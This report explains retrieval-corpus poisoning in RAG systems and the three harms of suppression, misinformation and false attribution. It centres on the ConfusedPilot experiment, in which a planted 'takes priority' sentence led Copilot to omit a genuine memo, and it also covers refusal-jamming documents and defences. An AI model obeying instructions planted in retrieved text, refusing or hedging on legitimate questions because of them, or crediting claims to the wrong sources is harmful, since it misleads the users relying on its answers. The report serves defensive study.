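# Three harms from poisoned retrieval corpora: content suppression, misinformation generation and false source attribution

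## What is a poisoned retrieval corpus?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents from a collection, called the retrieval corpus or knowledge base, and a language model uses them to answer a question. The corpus may hold a company's internal files, a set of clinical guidelines or a large part of the public web. Developers use RAG because a language model alone can draw only on its training data, and because an answer based on documents can cite them.

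A retrieval system's answers are only as reliable as the documents it draws on. A poisoned retrieval corpus is one in which someone has added or altered documents to distort those answers. The answers may omit legitimate material (content suppression), give false information drawn only from corrupted material (misinformation generation), or credit a claim to a source that did not supply it or does not support it (false source attribution).

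### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and to give to a model. OpenAI's file search tool for developers uses 800-token chunks by default (a token is a word or a piece of one), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400 tokens. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. Unlike keyword search, this lets the system find a relevant passage even if it shares no exact words with the question, according to Google's *Introducing the File Search Tool in Gemini API*.

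When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and compares it with every chunk. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this step as

$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where $q$ is the question, $D_1$ to $D_N$ are the stored documents or chunks, $E$ is the embedding model and $\sigma$ is a measure of similarity, such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Only the $k$ highest-scoring chunks, the top-k, go any further. Some systems rerank a longer list of candidates first. The number $k$ is usually small: the methods that *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses for comparison take the top 5, and the OpenAI tool passes on at most 20 chunks by default.

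The system then joins the question, the chunks and the developer's standing instructions into one text, from which the model writes its answer. Many products add citation markers, which can be wrong. Solovyev and Dwivedi (2026), in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*, announced markers that point to a page. According to OpenAI's *File search* guide, the answer includes references to files, but the tool returns the retrieved passages only if the developer asks for them.

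Suppose a firm has a RAG assistant that retrieves the top five of 4,000 chunks ($k = 5$) for each question. An employee asks how many days staff have to claim travel expenses, and the right answer is 60. The table uses invented scores to show what the model receives before and after someone plants one page with a false deadline.

| Rank | Clean corpus | Score | Poisoned corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
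| 1 | Finance policy: 60 days | 0.86 | Planted page: 30 days | 0.88 |
| 2 | Expenses FAQ: 60 days | 0.83 | Finance policy: 60 days | 0.86 |
| 3 | How to fill in the form | 0.79 | Expenses FAQ: 60 days | 0.83 |
| 4 | Late claims after sick leave | 0.74 | How to fill in the form | 0.79 |
| 5 | Hotel rates | 0.70 | Late claims after sick leave | 0.74 |

The page on hotel rates drops out of the results, which does no harm here. A second planted page would push out the rule on sick leave, which some employees need. The other chunks in the corpus don't affect this answer, no matter how many there are or how accurate they are.

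A large corpus therefore gives less protection than one might expect. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, an early paper on what they named corpus poisoning, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) added 50 short passages to a collection of 2.6 million. At least one of these passages reached the top 20 results for 99.4% of test questions with Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled examples, and for 18.8% with DPR, which was trained on pairs of questions and passages. With 500 added passages, the figure was at least 50% for every vector-based retriever in that comparison. BM25, an older keyword method, never retrieved the passages. The passages also worked poorly or not at all against retrievers other than the one they were built for, so the attacker needed to know which retriever was the target. The experiment tested only retrieval and did not have a language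 model write answers.

### What the model cannot tell apart

The model receives the joined text as one sequence of tokens. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how every token passes through the same attention mechanism (the operation by which a model relates each token to the others), with no built-in mark to separate instructions from data. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a retrieved document as a command. This is called indirect prompt injection.

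In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with queries that keep commands and data separate. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token.

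Developers can still label retrieved text as data, and he grants that this makes injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice that creates no hard boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible for models that map instructions and data into one vector space without enforced separation. The proof does not establish how rare successful injections can become. In one attempt at separation, the LLMON project's developers wrapped instructions and data in typed, numbered blocks and trained two small models to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. The models appear to learn this separation in training, which is probably weaker than the enforced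 kind the proof refers to.

Labels don't help with falsehood, which is a different problem. The ranking formula has no term for truth, so a page that gives a 30-day deadline is about as close to the employee's question as one that gives a 60-day deadline. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the standard design treats all retrieved documents as equally valid whatever their origin, and proposes multiplying each similarity score by a reliability weight for the type of source. This should help against an unknown website but would do little against a false page in a folder that the firm trusts.

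A model may resist a retrieved document that contradicts a well-known fact in its parametric memory, which is what it knows from training. It has no such memory of one firm's expenses deadline, and people build RAG systems in large part to supply private or recent facts like this. Better citation does not make up for the missing knowledge. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) treats invented references as a receding problem and argues that even a system that cites flawlessly still needs trustworthy sources.

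### Two attacks that resemble it

Data poisoning usually means corrupting the examples on which a model trains, which changes the model's parameters. *ToxicRAG* (2026) explains that corpus poisoning changes only the external documents and can alter answers without any retraining. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates attacks on training from attacks on a deployed system. An operator who finds a planted page can delete it and rebuild the index, but the effects of bad training data stay in the model. Some attacks combine both methods. In the backdoor attacks that Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker also trains the retriever, so that a trigger in the question fetches the planted text.

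Corpus poisoning partly overlaps with indirect prompt injection. The planted page in the example contains a false number but no command. *ToxicRAG* likewise puts misinformation in the corpus as declarative statements, so a filter that searches for commands finds nothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that injection detectors alone do not prevent corpus poisoning. But one document can contain both a falsehood and an instruction, and NIST lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection. In this report, corpus poisoning means tampering with the collection, and indirect prompt injection is one of the things a poisoned document may do.

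### Who can write to a corpus

A threat model states what an attacker can see and do. Tran and colleagues consider insert-only access realistic, meaning the attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot read or delete existing ones. Attackers also differ in what they know about the rest of the system. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A white-box attacker has the parameters of the retriever or the language model, which is plausible where a firm uses openly published models. An attack that works only in the white-box setting is weaker evidence that a system with secret components is vulnerable.

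If the corpus draws on the web, anyone who publishes a page or edits a wiki can insert text. Zhong and colleagues name Wikipedia and Reddit as open platforms of this kind. Inside an organisation, employees with access to a shared folder can insert text, and so can some outsiders. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, names email, shared drives and service-desk tickets as channels through which outside text may enter an index. A customer who files a complaint may therefore add text to the corpus. MITRE also lists third-party data services, so a supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can insert text too.

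A corpus can be corrupted without an attacker. The firm in the example may have left an old expenses policy, with a deadline of 90 days, in the folder. A clerk may mistype a figure, or a web crawler may collect a parody that any human reader would recognise. The retriever ranks such text by the same formula as everything else. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes a benchmark, RAGuard-Bench, that uses misinformation found naturally on the web, and Tran and colleagues cite evidence that typing errors can disrupt retrieval. Experiments with planted documents are a weaker guide to accidental corruption, because accidental errors are not optimised to outrank the correct page.

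### Terms for testing documents and answers

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. This is stricter than the measure Zhong and colleagues used, which counts an attack as successful if a planted passage reaches the top-k results.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

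$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

so if the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text scores high. The 2023 passages were unnatural enough for simple defences to exploit, but their inventors already expected fluent successors. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes attacks that have a language model write the poisoned document, which removes the odd wording. Its conclusion is that a defence based only on surface text works on ground the attacker controls.

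Other checks start from the answer and compare it with documents, but they don't test whether those documents are true. A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved documents, taken together, support the answer. If the assistant replies "30 days", the answer can pass because the planted page supports it. A support check tests whether the one source cited for a claim supports that claim. The "30 days" reply fails this check if it cites the finance policy, which gives 60 days, but passes if it cites the planted page.

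Source deletion tests whether a retrieved document affected the answer. The operator removes that document, runs the question again and checks whether the answer changes. If "30 days" becomes "60 days" once the planted page is gone, the answer depended on that page. If two planted pages agree, removing only one may change nothing. A document can also support an answer without having affected it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from parametric memory and then attach a correct citation that played no part in producing the answer.

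### How surveys and MITRE classify corpus poisoning

Xu and colleagues classify attacks by the point in the pipeline where the attacker first acts. Their collection covers 135 works up to April 2026, 64 mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences.

| Point in the pipeline | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| The retrieval step | 5 | 12 |
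| Retrieved text in front of the model | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private content | 16 | 19 |

Prompt injection is more common than the single attack paper in the third row suggests, because an attack that plants a document full of instructions is counted in the first row, where it begins. The shortage of defences at the corpus itself is less likely to result from how papers were classified, although the exact counts depend on screening by a language model and selection by experts. Xu and colleagues also record whether the attacker aims at a fixed set of known questions or at broader effects, such as slanting all future answers on a topic. Broader effects are the concern of 31 attack papers but only 2 defence papers.

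Tran and colleagues start from the attacker's objective, which may be to damage accuracy, fairness or privacy, and treat corpus poisoning as a way to damage the first two. They sort defences by stage and list traceback, the search for the documents responsible for a bad answer after it has appeared, as a separate stage. Xu and colleagues include traceback in protection of the corpus.

MITRE's ATLAS entry *RAG Poisoning* is broader than the false-document attack. It covers any malicious content placed where a RAG system will index it, whether false information, prompt injections or false entries. A false entry is text inside one stored document that the model treats as a separate document, possibly with an invented title, author and date. MITRE created the entry, numbered AML.T0070, in March 2025 and rates its maturity "Demonstrated", a level below the "Realized" rating it gives phishing.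 ATLAS lists manipulated citations in a separate entry.

These schemes offer limited help to a user who reads a wrong answer, because they mostly classify attacks by where the attacker acted or which property of the system was harmed. Xu and colleagues would probably count both an answer that omits the sick-leave rule and an answer that gives a false deadline as integrity failures, but a check that catches the false deadline can easily miss the omission.

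## Where does the division into three harms come from?

A division by what goes wrong in the answer comes from a security company's summary of one experiment. In 2024 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin planted forged documents where Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a firm's own files and email, would retrieve them. They called the attack ConfusedPilot. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, described it for Symmetry Systems, which sells data security software, and listed three effects that instructions inside a planted document can have:

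- content suppression, in which the AI disregards other relevant and legitimate content
- misinformation generation, in which the AI answers "using only the corrupted information"
- false attribution, in which the answer wrongly credits legitimate sources and so looks more credible

Mandy defines all three harms as effects of instructions. A false statement with no instruction in it, such as the one on the planted page about expenses, can have the same effects, so the definitions are more useful without that condition.

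*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the summary, sorts its attacks by the security property they damage (integrity, availability or confidentiality) and does not contain the list of three harms. A press report published on 17 October 2024 (Sivesind, 2024) shares whole phrases with the summary, so the summary was in circulation by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* also repeated the three effects in Mandy's order, and trade press readers would have seen the division there without seeing the experiment.

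Mohit Tiwari, who led the university team, is also the chief executive of Symmetry Systems. On 23 October 2024, Symmetry Systems (2024) announced a product to protect against ConfusedPilot, and Mandy's summary recommends the kind of tool the company sells. This commercial interest is a reason to check the summary's broader claims, such as that the attack "affects all major RAG implementations", but it doesn't count against the experiment.

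### The forged sales report

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Here the deputy is Copilot, and the attacker is an employee who can save a file to the company drive and share it with a colleague. She cannot open the colleague's other documents, change the colleague's question or alter the model.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain the attack with an invented clothing firm. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes in a memo that sales of fleece jackets rose in all three of her regions and that the firm will expand into a fourth. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, claims in a rival report that sales fell in every region and that the firm is closing its operations there. Bob, the executive sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

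With only the forged report in place, Copilot gave Bob both versions and a link to each file. The researchers call this a failed attack, since Bob would suspect that one report was false and would probably question Eve's. Eve then added a sentence to her report claiming that it took priority over all other documents. Copilot reported only the fall in sales and the planned closure, linked only to Eve's file and left out Alice's memo. The attack worked whether the added sentence was at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

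According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, both reports still reached the model, but it treated Eve's sentence as an instruction, so the true memo was lost while the model was writing rather than during retrieval. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from Copilot's behaviour and could not look inside the product. Because Eve's sentence mentions no particular question, they expect it to affect any question on the topic, unlike PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack aimed at questions chosen in advance.

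Other versions of the forgery changed what Bob could check:

- When Eve's report also asked, on privacy grounds, that nobody cite it, Copilot gave the false answer with no link. Bob could then trust an answer he had no way to verify, or reject every answer without a citation.
- When the report claimed to be confidential, Copilot would not answer at all, and Bob lost access to Alice's genuine figures as well.
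- When Eve deleted the forgery, Copilot went on using it for a short time and gave a link that led to an error page.

The dead link appeared because Copilot searches a stored copy of the files, which is updated some time after the drive changes. Because of the same delay, Copilot revealed a confidential document after its owner had deleted it. This breach of privacy doesn't fit any of Mandy's three effects.

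The false figures can also persist after Eve deletes her file. If Bob pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document, Copilot may later retrieve that document, whose author is honest. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report that they chained two of their attacks, though they give few details.

### How quickly the answers changed

For the measurements, the researchers filled a SharePoint drive (Microsoft's shared file storage) with 100 to 500 genuine documents on the targeted topic. They added forged documents equal to 1% or 10% of that number and repeated one question until the answer changed. The table gives the delay in seconds for 100 and 500 genuine documents.

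| Effect of the forgery | 100 genuine, 1 forged | 100 genuine, 10 forged | 500 genuine, 5 forged | 500 genuine, 50 forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the forgery appears | 74 | 84 | 336 | 406 |
| Citation disappears | 213 | 262 | 623 | 687 |
| No answer | 284 | 374 | 672 | 712 |
| Citation disappears, priority claim already working | 38 | 43 | 87 | 107 |
| No answer, priority claim already working | 57 | 62 | 104 | 138 |

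Suppressing the true report took about one to seven minutes. The delay grew with the number of documents, which RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute to the time Copilot needs to index them. Extra forgeries slowed the change slightly. The delay also grew when the attacker could open only half of the 500 genuine documents, from 336 to 587 seconds with five forgeries. The researchers don't explain this, and it is hard to see why indexing should depend on what the attacker can read.

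After Eve deleted the malicious file, Copilot kept using its content for about 42 seconds. When she removed only the false text from the file, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. Genuine confidential material lasted longer, about 164 seconds after the file was deleted and 183 seconds after the text was deleted.

In the experiment, the malicious content survived for little more than a minute. In the summary, Mandy warns of false information that survives the removal of the original document and leads to a series of poor decisions over time. But lasting damage would require someone to save or act on the answer before the content was removed, or nobody to notice the forgery and remove it.

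All of these numbers measure time. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give no attack success rate, so readers can't tell whether Copilot followed the planted sentence nearly always or only sometimes. They list several wordings they tried for each purpose but don't compare how often each worked. They also didn't study whether real employees would believe the answers.

Copilot was the only product in the experiment. SPARK Lab's *ConfusedPilot*, the university group's project page, reports that the problem also appeared in systems using Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but gives no data. The report is some reason to think the weakness is general, since those systems also mix documents and instructions in one prompt, but it does not show that every major RAG product was vulnerable.

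The timings may not fit today's Copilot either. According to Microsoft's documentation, new SharePoint files that two or more people can open are added to the Copilot index once a day, while changes to files already in the index are picked up immediately. A delay of one to twelve minutes matches neither. Microsoft may have changed the schedule, or Copilot may have found the new files through its keyword search before the daily update. Either way, a firm should not count on having a day to find false text, because someone can also insert it into a file already in the index.

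### Why it worked

RoyChowdhury and colleagues name three causes. One is that language models have no internal access control. An operating system records who may read or change each file, but once a passage is in the prompt, the model cannot reliably apply a separate rule to it.

Another is the mixing of instructions and data in one text. The researchers add that developers cannot simply forbid a model to follow instructions it retrieves, because some tasks require it. For example, a user may ask Copilot to summarise last season's sales according to the firm's own guide to writing summaries, which the model must retrieve and follow. Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist who runs the security firm Mindgard, similarly told The Stack that it is difficult to defend against the attack without making the retrieved information less useful.

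The remaining cause is the lag between the drive and the index. Copilot searches an existing index because rebuilding it for every question would be slow and expensive. The lag explains the dead link and the leak of deleted files, but not the disappearance of Alice's memo. An up-to-date index would still have contained both reports, and Eve's sentence would have had the same effect.

According to the project page, the fault lies instead with firms that set up access control badly. That explanation fits the leaked confidential file better than the sales report, because Eve needed only the right to share a report with a senior colleague, which most firms give their staff on purpose. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told The Stack that he recommends a closed collection that employees cannot freely add instructions to. This would stop Eve, but it would also keep out much of the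 everyday material that people want Copilot to search.

### What Microsoft has changed since

Mandy writes that Microsoft approached the researchers after they presented ConfusedPilot at the DEF CON security conference. Microsoft has since described several defences against indirect prompt injection, but it does not present them as a response to this study.

Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, its method for labelling outside text as data. The developer puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between all its words, or encodes it, and then tells the model not to obey any text marked this way. A separate classifier, Prompt Shields, checks for injected instructions before the model answers. Microsoft considers both defences probabilistic and designs its products assuming that some injections will get through.

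For those cases the company concentrates on limiting the damage, mainly by blocking ways to send data out and requiring the user's consent for certain actions. These safeguards do little for someone who merely reads and believes a false answer. The company treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, and gives stolen data and unintended actions as examples. A false sales figure might not qualify, even if Bob closes three regions because of it.

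The change most relevant to Eve's attack concerns shared files. Microsoft states in its announcement of new alerts in Defender, its security software, that Copilot ignores any instructions it detects in retrieved content. Security staff can also see which SharePoint file contained them. If the detector recognises Eve's sentence as an attack, this could lead an investigator to her report even when Copilot's answer has no citation. Her sentence may be harder to recognise than a command to forward someone's email, because it resembles an ordinary note that one version of a document replaces another.

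More recent controls deal mainly with outsiders. In a 2026 notice to administrators, Microsoft announced that its email filter would by default quarantine messages it identifies as prompt injection. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a setting that keeps email from outside the organisation away from Copilot. The setting treats internal messages as trusted, although the article acknowledges that colleagues may be wrong too. Eve is a colleague, so neither measure affects her.

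Administrators can also hide an entire SharePoint site from Copilot, and Microsoft extended this control in 2026. It would help with a folder that the firm already knows to be unreliable, but it would remove the folder's genuine documents from Copilot's answers along with the false ones.

None of these announcements gives a detection rate for instructions in shared files. Microsoft's security documentation advises people to use their own judgement to guard against wrong answers in general. ConfusedPilot is therefore good evidence that one sentence in a colleague's file could suppress a true document in 2024, but a firm cannot use it to estimate how likely that is now.

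### Whether the experiment showed all three harms

The experiment supports content suppression best because it allows a direct comparison. Copilot presented Alice's memo when the forgery stood alone and omitted the memo after Eve added one sentence.

Misinformation generation is less clear, because the answers printed in the paper mix the two reports:

| Region | Alice's memo | Eve's forgery | Copilot's answer, as printed |
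|---|---|---|---|
| North | $11.1m, up 65% | $1.1m, down 65% | $11.1m, down 65% |
| West | $14.1m, up 25% | $4.1m, down 25% | $14.1m, down 25% |
| South | $25.3m, up 35% | $5.3m, down 35% | $25.3m, down 35% |

The answer combines Alice's amounts with Eve's direction of change. Taken literally, it drew on Alice's memo as well as the corrupted information, even though Copilot never mentioned her. RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not comment on the mixture. The same amounts appear in every printed answer that gives figures, including the one from before the attack, so someone may have adapted a single template for the paper. Applying source deletion to Alice's memo could have settled whether it influenced the answer.

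False attribution has the weakest support of the three harms. The attacks that the paper sets out to demonstrate remove the citation or leave a dead link, and neither credits a claim to an innocent source. Crediting Eve's claim to Alice gives a careful reader a reason to believe it, whereas a missing citation gives that reader a reason to doubt it.

Two of the printed answers credit the wrong person, though the researchers discuss neither case. After Eve deletes her file, Copilot's answer names Alice as the author of the report of falling sales, but the dead link bears Eve's name. In the supposedly failed attack, the links are swapped, so the marker after Eve's claim leads to Alice's memo. Either could be Copilot's error or a mistake made in preparing the paper.

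The project page is more definite than the paper about the third harm. It describes an attacker who gets the model to attribute misinformation to another user, and refers to demonstrations that showed the effect on attribution. Mandy may have taken the third harm from those demonstrations. The paper does not measure this harm, so evidence about how often it happens has to come from other work.

### How the three harms relate

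The harms overlap, and one of them usually entails another. Let $L$ be the legitimate material that the answer would have used if the corpus were clean, $P$ the corrupted material and $U$ the material that the answer actually used. Suppression has occurred if poisoned content kept some of $L$ out of $U$:

$$L \setminus U \neq \varnothing$$

An answer is a case of misinformation generation if it is false and uses only corrupted material, so that $U \subseteq P$. Since no document is both legitimate and corrupted, $U$ then contains nothing from $L$. If $L$ is not empty, the answer omits all of $L$ and is also a case of suppression.

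The exception is a question that the corpus has no legitimate material about. If the firm had never written down its expenses deadline, a planted page could give a false one without displacing anything.

Suppression can occur without misinformation. Planted pages may push out the rule on sick leave and leave the answer true but incomplete, or a false claim of confidentiality may lead to no answer at all. False attribution is independent of both because it concerns the link between a claim and its source. The table applies the definitions to possible answers about the expenses deadline, which is 60 days in the finance policy and 30 days in the planted page.

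| Answer | Suppression | Misinformation generation | False attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, citing the planted page | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 days, citing the finance policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 days, citing the policy, without the sick-leave rule that planted pages pushed out | Yes | No | No |
| The same incomplete answer, citing the page on hotel rates | Yes | No | Yes |
| No answer, because a planted page claims to be confidential | Yes | No | No |
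| Both deadlines, each with the right link | No | No | No |
| Both deadlines, with the links swapped | No | No | Yes |
| 30 days from the planted page, with genuine advice on filling in the form, each with the right link | Yes | No | No |

The last answer shows how narrow Mandy's "only" is. It gives the employee a false deadline, but it falls outside the definition of misinformation generation because of one genuine passage about the form. Copilot's printed answer, which mixes Alice's amounts with Eve's direction of change, falls outside the definition for the same reason.

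An evaluator can avoid this by applying the definition to each claim instead of the whole answer. The 30-day deadline then counts as misinformation even in an answer that gives both versions with the right links and omits nothing legitimate. Misinformation therefore entails suppression only when the evaluator judges whole answers. Two studies that count differently can report different rates for the same answers.

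## How does poisoned content keep legitimate material out of an answer, and how can that be noticed?

Poisoned content can suppress legitimate material by four routes:

- displacement: planted documents take places in the top-k, so legitimate documents never reach the model
- disregard: the model receives the legitimate documents but leaves them out of its answer
- refusal: the system declines to answer
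- soft failure: the system gives a fluent answer that commits to nothing

The routes leave different traces, so a check that finds one may miss another.

### Displacement from the top-k

Suppose someone plants three pages about expenses in the firm's folder instead of one. The assistant still passes five chunks to the model, so only two places are left for the firm's own documents. The scores in this example are also invented.

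| Place | Clean corpus | Score | Three planted pages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance policy | 0.86 | Planted page A | 0.88 |
| 2 | Expenses FAQ | 0.83 | Planted page B | 0.87 |
| 3 | How to fill in the form | 0.79 | Finance policy | 0.86 |
| 4 | Late claims after sick leave | 0.74 | Expenses FAQ | 0.83 |
| 5 | Hotel rates | 0.70 | Planted page C | 0.80 |

Page C does not need to outrank the finance policy. It takes fifth place by beating the guide to the form. In general, if $m$ planted documents reach the top-k, a legitimate document that ranked $r$-th in the clean corpus stays in only if

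$$r \le k - m$$

Here $k - m = 2$. The 60-day deadline still reaches the model because the two best-ranked documents both give it. The sick-leave rule doesn't, because it appears only in the fourth-ranked document. Displacement is therefore most dangerous for facts that few documents contain, or that matter to only some of the people who ask.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues measured losses of this kind in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (November 2026). They took 623 questions from two public test collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition), which label the documents relevant to each question. For each question they added five documents written to match it, equal to 0.10% of one collection and 0.14% of the other. The table shows the share of questions that still had at least one relevant document in the top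 ten results.

| Retriever | SciFact, clean | SciFact, poisoned | NFCorpus, clean | NFCorpus, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 80.0% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| LSA (an older vector method) | 45.3% | 36.7% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| Hybrid of the two | 66.3% | 54.7% | 62.2% | 55.1% |

With the hybrid retriever, planted documents took an average of five of the top ten places on SciFact and just over four on NFCorpus. The losses in the table are smaller than these numbers suggest, because a relevant document that ranked in the top five stays in the top ten even when planted documents take five places. But the measure counts a question as safe if even one relevant document remains, so it understates how much relevant material disappears. When the researchers attacked all the SciFact questions at once, the hybrid retriever's figure fell to 41.0%, because documents written for one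 question also displaced results for others.

Sung and colleagues then tried a filter that rejects any document containing nearly all of a question's words. It kept the targeted documents out of the top ten on both collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the filter lowered ranking quality on the clean SciFact collection only slightly, from 0.465 to 0.440. On clean NFCorpus it halved ranking quality, from 0.267 to 0.134, probably because the questions there are so short that many genuine documents contain every word. When planted documents shared only four words with the question, a filter strict enough to stop most of them cut clean ranking quality below 0.1 on both collections.

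A defence can therefore also suppress legitimate material. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another case, in which a system that classifies network traffic used a filter for outlying documents, and the filter removed genuine descriptions of rare kinds of attack. Such descriptions are already among the material most threatened by displacement by poisoned content.

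The stress test measures only retrieval, not how a missing document affects the answer. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of question answering over long documents, suggests how large that effect could be, though it involved no attacker. It compares a model's accuracy when it receives exactly the pages it needs with its accuracy when a retriever chooses the pages. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 35 to 39 percentage points when the retriever missed a needed page, but only 1.9 to 4.2 points when it found them all. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) offers similar evidence for systems that search an AI agent's stored history. On one benchmark, these systems retrieved enough evidence for only 19% to 45% of questions, but when they did, they answered 80% to 90% correctly.

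### Disregard of documents the model has received

Copilot's omission of Alice's memo was probably a case of disregard, since the researchers believe the memo had reached the model. A planted document can cause disregard with an instruction or with a plain statement that the correct answer is out of date. An operator can tell disregard from displacement by checking the retrieval log. If the missing document is in the log, the retriever found it and the model left it out when writing the answer.

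Models also leave out relevant documents when nobody has poisoned the corpus. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts assessed answers to 200 questions, with 16 retrieved passages for each. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, cited 28%. The small losses of the newest models in *VELD-QA* suggest that this has improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lost 26 and 20 points even with every needed page present. In 87% of those errors the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, so a correct citation did not mean that the answer contained the right information from the page.

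### Refusal

The main study of this kind of suppression, *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), added one document per question to a corpus of millions. The system retrieved five documents for each question ($k = 5$), so the model still received four genuine ones. The study aimed for three kinds of refusal, on the grounds that the system lacks the information, that an answer would be unsafe, or that an answer would be false or misleading. A question counts as "jammed" if the system answers it before the document is added but not afterwards.

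The attacker in this experiment could query the system and edit the planted document, but did not know which models the system used. The table shows the share of questions jammed by documents that contained no instruction. Each range covers two sets of 100 questions and two retrievers.

| Model | Lack of information | Unsafe | False or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–65% | 63–72% | 60–72% |
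| Llama-2-13B | 53–60% | 51–56% | 52–57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–69% | 47–73% | 45–63% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–52% | 41–54% | 41–50% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% | 36–44% | 34–46% |
| Mistral-7B | 34–44% | 31–45% | 28–36% |

A control experiment showed that the planted document's content caused the refusals, and that losing one genuine document from the top five did not explain them on its own.

Shafran and colleagues compared three models of similar size on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness. Llama-2-7B, the easiest model to jam, scored highest both overall and for avoiding toxic text. They argue that models score well partly by declining doubtful requests, a tendency the attack exploits. This is plausible, but three models are a small sample, one of them was a variant of the model in the experiment, and rankings from other safety benchmarks did not match the results. Still, the comparison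 shows that a high safety score does not guarantee resistance to jamming.

A document built against one model rarely worked on another. Documents built against one small model silenced the other small models on at most 19% of questions, and eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on at most 13%. These low rates do not show that larger models are safer, because documents built directly against larger models sometimes worked. In a trial with only ten questions, such documents silenced GPT-4o on one question, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on three each. The researchers call their results on larger models inconclusive. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

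Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used planted text to trigger the models' safety guardrails and got higher refusal rates from some large models. GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions in HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, and about 25% in two other sets. One document could also block answers to several questions. When the attacker had access to the retriever's parameters, 785 documents reached the top five results for 3,724 HotpotQA questions, nearly five questions per document. On the other two sets, each document reached about one question or fewer, so the number depends on how similar the questions are.

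Retrieving more documents does not reliably prevent jamming. When Shafran and colleagues retrieved ten documents instead of five, the jamming rate fell from 66% to 51% for Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna-7B, but in experiments by Suo and colleagues the rate rose with the number of documents retrieved. A perplexity filter worked better. The poisoned documents in Shafran and colleagues' study had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine ones, and those of Suo and colleagues also stood out by perplexity.

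### Soft failure

If an employee asks about the expenses deadline, a system in soft failure might reply that deadlines depend on several factors and that sources differ. The reply is polite and on topic but doesn't help the employee. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used planted documents to produce such vague answers to over 79% of targeted questions, with outright refusals below 15%. They chose questions that the system had answered substantively without the planted documents, and a language model graded how useful each answer was. The main results come from three small open models, but the planted documents also affected commercial ones.

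The usual signs of a jammed system were mostly absent. Standard refusal classifiers flagged almost none of the answers. A perplexity filter performed close to chance on one set of questions, and on a set about finance the planted documents scored as more natural than the genuine ones. Raising $k$ from four to ten did not help either.

### Why readers and automated judges miss omissions

A reader who doubts a false claim can check it, as an employee might check the 30-day deadline in the finance policy. But an employee who has never heard of the sick-leave rule has no reason to look for it, and the answer seems complete without it.

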